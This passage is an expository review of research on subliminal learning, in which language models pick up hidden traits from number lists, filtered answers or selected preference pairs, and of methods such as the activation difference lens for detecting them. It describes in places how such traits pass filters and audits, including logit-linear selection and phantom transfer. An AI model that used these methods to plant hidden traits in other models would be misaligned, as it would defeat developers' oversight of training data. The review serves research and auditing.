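The liking for owls passes between copies of the same model, but Dubiński and colleagues note that it did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The effect of the lists therefore depends on the student's parameters, so the lists are not a code that any model can decode.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, describe a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps to explain why. In a simplified version, the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training on the trait then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For a given input, let the matrix $J$ describe how small changes in the parameters alter the model's output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to reduce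 the squared difference, its parameters change by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, and

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The inner product is never negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's own change, whether the input is a number list, a picture or random noise. If the two models start with different parameters, the same $J$ no longer describes both, and the argument fails. The argument also covers only one small step and a teacher whose parameters have changed. The owl experiment used a system prompt, which does not change the teacher's parameters, so it needs a further explanation.

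Chauhan and Shah tested the idea on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The student was trained on random noise alone to match three of the teacher's outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It still recognised 54.3 per cent of digits, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When they trained the teacher with much larger steps, it moved further from the starting point it shared with the student. The teacher recognised 94.8 per cent of digits, but its student recognised only 10.4 per cent.

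The condition is not absolute for language models. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models, though it was weak.

### Entangled tokens

Zur and colleagues propose that the link comes from pairs of tokens whose probabilities rise together. A model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in the vector from which it computes their probabilities, so those probabilities cannot all vary independently. Raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of "087". The teacher would then write "087" a little more often, the student would learn to do the same, and the student's probability of "owl" would also rise. Training a model with DPO on only "No" and "Never" can make "Yes" more likely for a similar geometric reason.

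Without any training, they raised the probability of a Qwen model naming "cat" as its favourite animal from 1 to 90 per cent by telling it that it loved the number 23. They also had the teacher avoid tokens with a probability below 5 per cent, where they expected most entangled tokens to be, and the success rate of subliminal learning fell from 60 to about 28 per cent.

Avoiding unlikely tokens, however, changes much more than the frequency of "087", because it changes which number the teacher writes wherever it is uncertain. Nief and colleagues found that the liking for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, and so almost never wrote an unlikely one. The liking for eagles transferred better with more random sampling.

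The geometry also poorly predicts which numbers affect which animals. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) compared the similarity of the output vectors for 18 animals and 1,110 numbers with how much each number in the prompt favoured each animal. The average correlation was 0.188 in Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to less than 4 per cent of the variation, and 0.108 in the 70B version.

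Qwen models pose another problem because they write numbers one digit at a time, so they have no single token for "087". When Velmurugan scored all the digits in two Qwen models, the correlations were about −0.05. These tests concern prompting, so they do not rule out a role for entangled tokens in training.

Chauhan and Shah found the link between numbers and animals for 18 of 20 animals in a Llama model trained as an assistant, but for only 1 of 20 in its base model. The two models' output vectors are almost the same, so their geometry alone cannot explain the difference.

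The usual measure divides an animal's probability with the number prompt by its probability without it. Chauhan and Shah found that this ratio tends to be higher for animals that had a low probability to begin with, much as ratios of word counts tend to be higher for rare words. An animal's starting probability explained 70 per cent of the variation in the ratio but only 9 per cent of the variation in the difference between the two probabilities.

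*Was it owl a dream*, a forum post about one night's work on a small Llama model, suggests that the entangled numbers may be a product of selection. Telling the model to love an animal shifted nearly all the number tokens by a similar amount, and the supposedly entangled ones were those at the top of the range. Its author calls the results inconclusive.

### Divergence tokens

Simon Schrodi and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2025. Suppose a list so far reads "654, 823, 5". A teacher told to love owls might most probably continue with a 7, and one told to love cats with a 1. At most other positions, both would choose the same digit. A divergence token stands at a position where the teachers' choices differ:

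$$\arg\max_v \pi(v \mid s_{\text{owl}}, x, y_{<t}) \;\neq\; \arg\max_v \pi(v \mid s_{\text{cat}}, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, $x$ the request for numbers and $y_{<t}$ the list so far. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) explain in *Subliminal Steering* that several continuations are about equally plausible at such positions, so a small influence from the system prompt can decide between them. A 7 may point to owls at one position and to cats at another, and counting all the sevens would miss both.

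Schrodi and colleagues tested both explanations by controlling which tokens the student learned from. According to Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the trait still transferred when the student learned only from tokens that were not entangled. Nief and colleagues report that it disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues excluded the divergence tokens from the training loss. The available tests compare as follows:

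| Change | Effect on transfer | Fits entangled tokens? | Fits divergence tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the numbers | falls drastically | no | yes |
| Avoid unlikely tokens | success falls from 60% to about 28% | yes | yes |
| Always write the likeliest token | strongest for cats, weaker for eagles | poorly | yes |
| Learn only from non-entangled tokens | continues | no | yes |
| Exclude divergence tokens | disappears | only if the two kinds overlap | yes |

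Divergence tokens fit the evidence better, but partly because of how Schrodi and colleagues define them. If both teachers always choose their most probable token, they would have written the same text at all other positions, so that text contains little information about which animal the teacher loves. Removing the divergence tokens should therefore remove the effect under almost any theory. The result shows where the signal is, but not why learning to write a 7 at one of those positions should make a model prefer owls.

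Transfer also depends on the wording around the numbers. Chauhan and Shah note that Schrodi and colleagues found it fragile when they paraphrased the prompts. Nief and colleagues found that it also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on number lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time when tested with the standard system prompt used in its training. Without a system prompt, it did so 12.9 per cent of the time, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. An auditor who used a different system prompt could miss the trait.

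### A direction in the activations

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues argue that the instruction to love owls acts much like such a vector. In their account, the instruction nudges many of the teacher's choices of digit, and the easiest way for a student to reproduce those choices is to learn a similar nudge, which also pushes its answers about animals towards owls.

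One test used the average difference between the teacher's activations with and without the animal prompt as a direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented almost all of the transfer. Reversing the change along the direction that the student had learned instead removed more than half of the trait.

The vector also helps to predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the traits that Blank and colleagues could induce by adding the teacher's vector were generally the ones that students learned from numbers (rank correlation 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector nor training on the numbers had any effect. Different models represent concepts in different directions, which would explain why transfer usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model.

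*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) supports the idea that the signal is simple but widely spread. Its student models matched the teacher's internal state on only a few randomly chosen dimensions, and the liking for cats largely disappeared only when that number was cut to one.

A single vector is probably only part of the explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters in a phrase, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, while the best steering vector they could find reached only 48.8 per cent. A student trained on the untrained model's answers did not improve.

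### The same numbers, 3 or 87 per cent

Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about whether subliminal learning is a general effect or a quirk of one training method. Most experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small addition to each matrix:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the addition can have, and $\alpha$ scales its size. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. It did not occur when they trained all the parameters, or in Llama 3.1 at any setting they tried. They concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA.

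Feng and colleagues found that Nief and colleagues had compared the ranks using a single learning rate, although low ranks need a much higher one. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the liking for cats most strongly. Training all the parameters also transferred the liking when 500,000 lists were used instead of 25,800. The number of different lists mattered more than the number of training steps, since going through 10,000 lists 40 times had less effect at high ranks than going through 25,800 lists twice.

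They suggest that the limits on training make the effect strong. A model with many free parameters can memorise individual lists, but one with few has to find a simple change that fits all of them, and "behave like a model that loves cats" may be such a change. This would also explain why experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) also notes this need, but attributes it to noise in the signal.

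Transfer also depends on how the teacher is given its trait. Morgulis and Hewitt found that a system prompt produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. When they instead added a steering vector to the teacher, the trait transferred in all four, including with plain gradient descent and when they trained all the parameters.

The same 25,800 lists barely change one student and lead another to name a new favourite animal in 87 per cent of its answers, so nobody can judge from the data alone whether the lists are harmless. A developer who wants to know what a model will learn from a data set has to test the data with the real model's training settings.

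### Hidden preferences in ordinary pairs

Preference pairs can pass on hidden traits as well. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which needs no new text. It takes an existing preference data set and measures how much an instruction $s$, such as "You really love owls", would shift a model towards the preferred response in each pair:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, s)}{\pi(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}$$

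They kept the pairs with the highest $w$ and trained a small OLMo model on them with DPO. With suitable settings, the model wrote more about owls in its stories. Raising $\beta$ made the transfer stronger, even though a higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model.

A preferred response that mentions owls would score highly, so an ordinary word count should still be the first check on such data. If the count reveals nothing, the trait may come from many tiny differences that point in the same direction. The data gap for any one token can then be close to zero, while the sum over thousands of pairs still changes the model.

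Some training data contain traces of a trait even when they appear to contain none. In another method, phantom transfer, a teacher model is told to like, for example, the United Kingdom, and then answers ordinary instructions. A filter removes answers that seem to favour the country. Models trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the preference, even if they have a different starting point from the teacher, which rarely happens with number lists. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators could often identify the preference by reading the answers that remained. A more thorough search, perhaps with sparse autoencoder features, might find such traces automatically.

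Human raters might leave hidden traces too, for example if people from one country prefer a style that a model associates with that country's opinions. An informal experiment described on a forum tested this with neutral conversations. The experimenters trained four copies of a small Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) on choices by raters in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, using about 600 preference pairs per country.

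The American and British models differed only slightly in style. A comparison of 150 answers from the American model with 140 from the British one on 22 features showed reliable differences in three: the number of colons, the number of question marks and the variety of vocabulary. If the features were independent and the models did not differ, 22 tests at the 5 per cent level would still produce three or more such results about one time in ten. A classifier using all 22 features identified the model correctly 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for always guessing "American".

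On a set of 2,556 survey questions, none of the four models agreed significantly better with its own raters' country than with the others. The Chilean and Mexican models were, if anything, closer to other countries' opinions. This is weak evidence that such transfer doesn't happen, because 600 pairs is very few compared with the data in most subliminal learning experiments. Human raters also don't share a starting model with Qwen, so there is little reason to expect the same mechanism. As a control, training two models on separate halves of one country's pairs would show how much two models differ by chance.

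### Reading what a model learned from unrelated text

If the words in the data don't reveal a trait, the change inside the model might. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 passages, mostly web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the old model's activations at a middle layer from the new model's, and averaged over the passages:

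$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the position and $i$ is the passage. Effects specific to one passage tend to average out, leaving a shift that the new model makes on any text.

Their method, the activation difference lens, turns this shift into words in two ways. The first inserts the shift into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens, then checks which tokens the model predicts. The second adds a multiple of the shift to the model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever the model learned.

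Minder and colleagues applied the lens to 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned on narrow material. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, and most of the others had learned bad advice or a word-guessing game. An agent based on GPT-5 received the results and had to work out what each model's training had been about. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that it had found the general topic:

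| Information given to the agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents without the lens also saw ordinary answers to 20 prompts, so having more text to read does not fully explain the advantage. But recognising a topic is much easier than recovering what the model learned about it. Even with the lens, the agent got a grade of 4 or more for fewer than a third of the models.

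Only one of the 33 models had learned its trait subliminally, a Qwen model trained on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A count of the training data could have produced only numbers, but the lens worked very well and produced tokens including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues amplified the shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". The agent identified the preference for cats without asking the model any questions.

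The lens does not show where the trait came from, because "cat" would also appear in the results if the model had been trained on stories about cats. It also requires access to both models' activations, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial chatbots.

The method works much less well when the training data are varied. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into sets of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 web texts made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. In one Llama model, the smallest addition reduced the traces to the baseline level, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad assistant training left few traces or none.

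Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns the same topic, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring that topic. They tested this by undoing the shift in three models. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

They tried the mixtures only with false facts, so it is still unclear whether a liking for cats would survive in a model trained on both number lists and ordinary conversations, and whether the lens would still detect it. A researcher could train several students with increasing amounts of ordinary text, then check whether each one names the cat as its favourite animal and whether the lens produces "cat". If the lens missed the preference in students that still had it, a developer could not treat finding nothing with the lens as proof that a model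 had learned nothing hidden.
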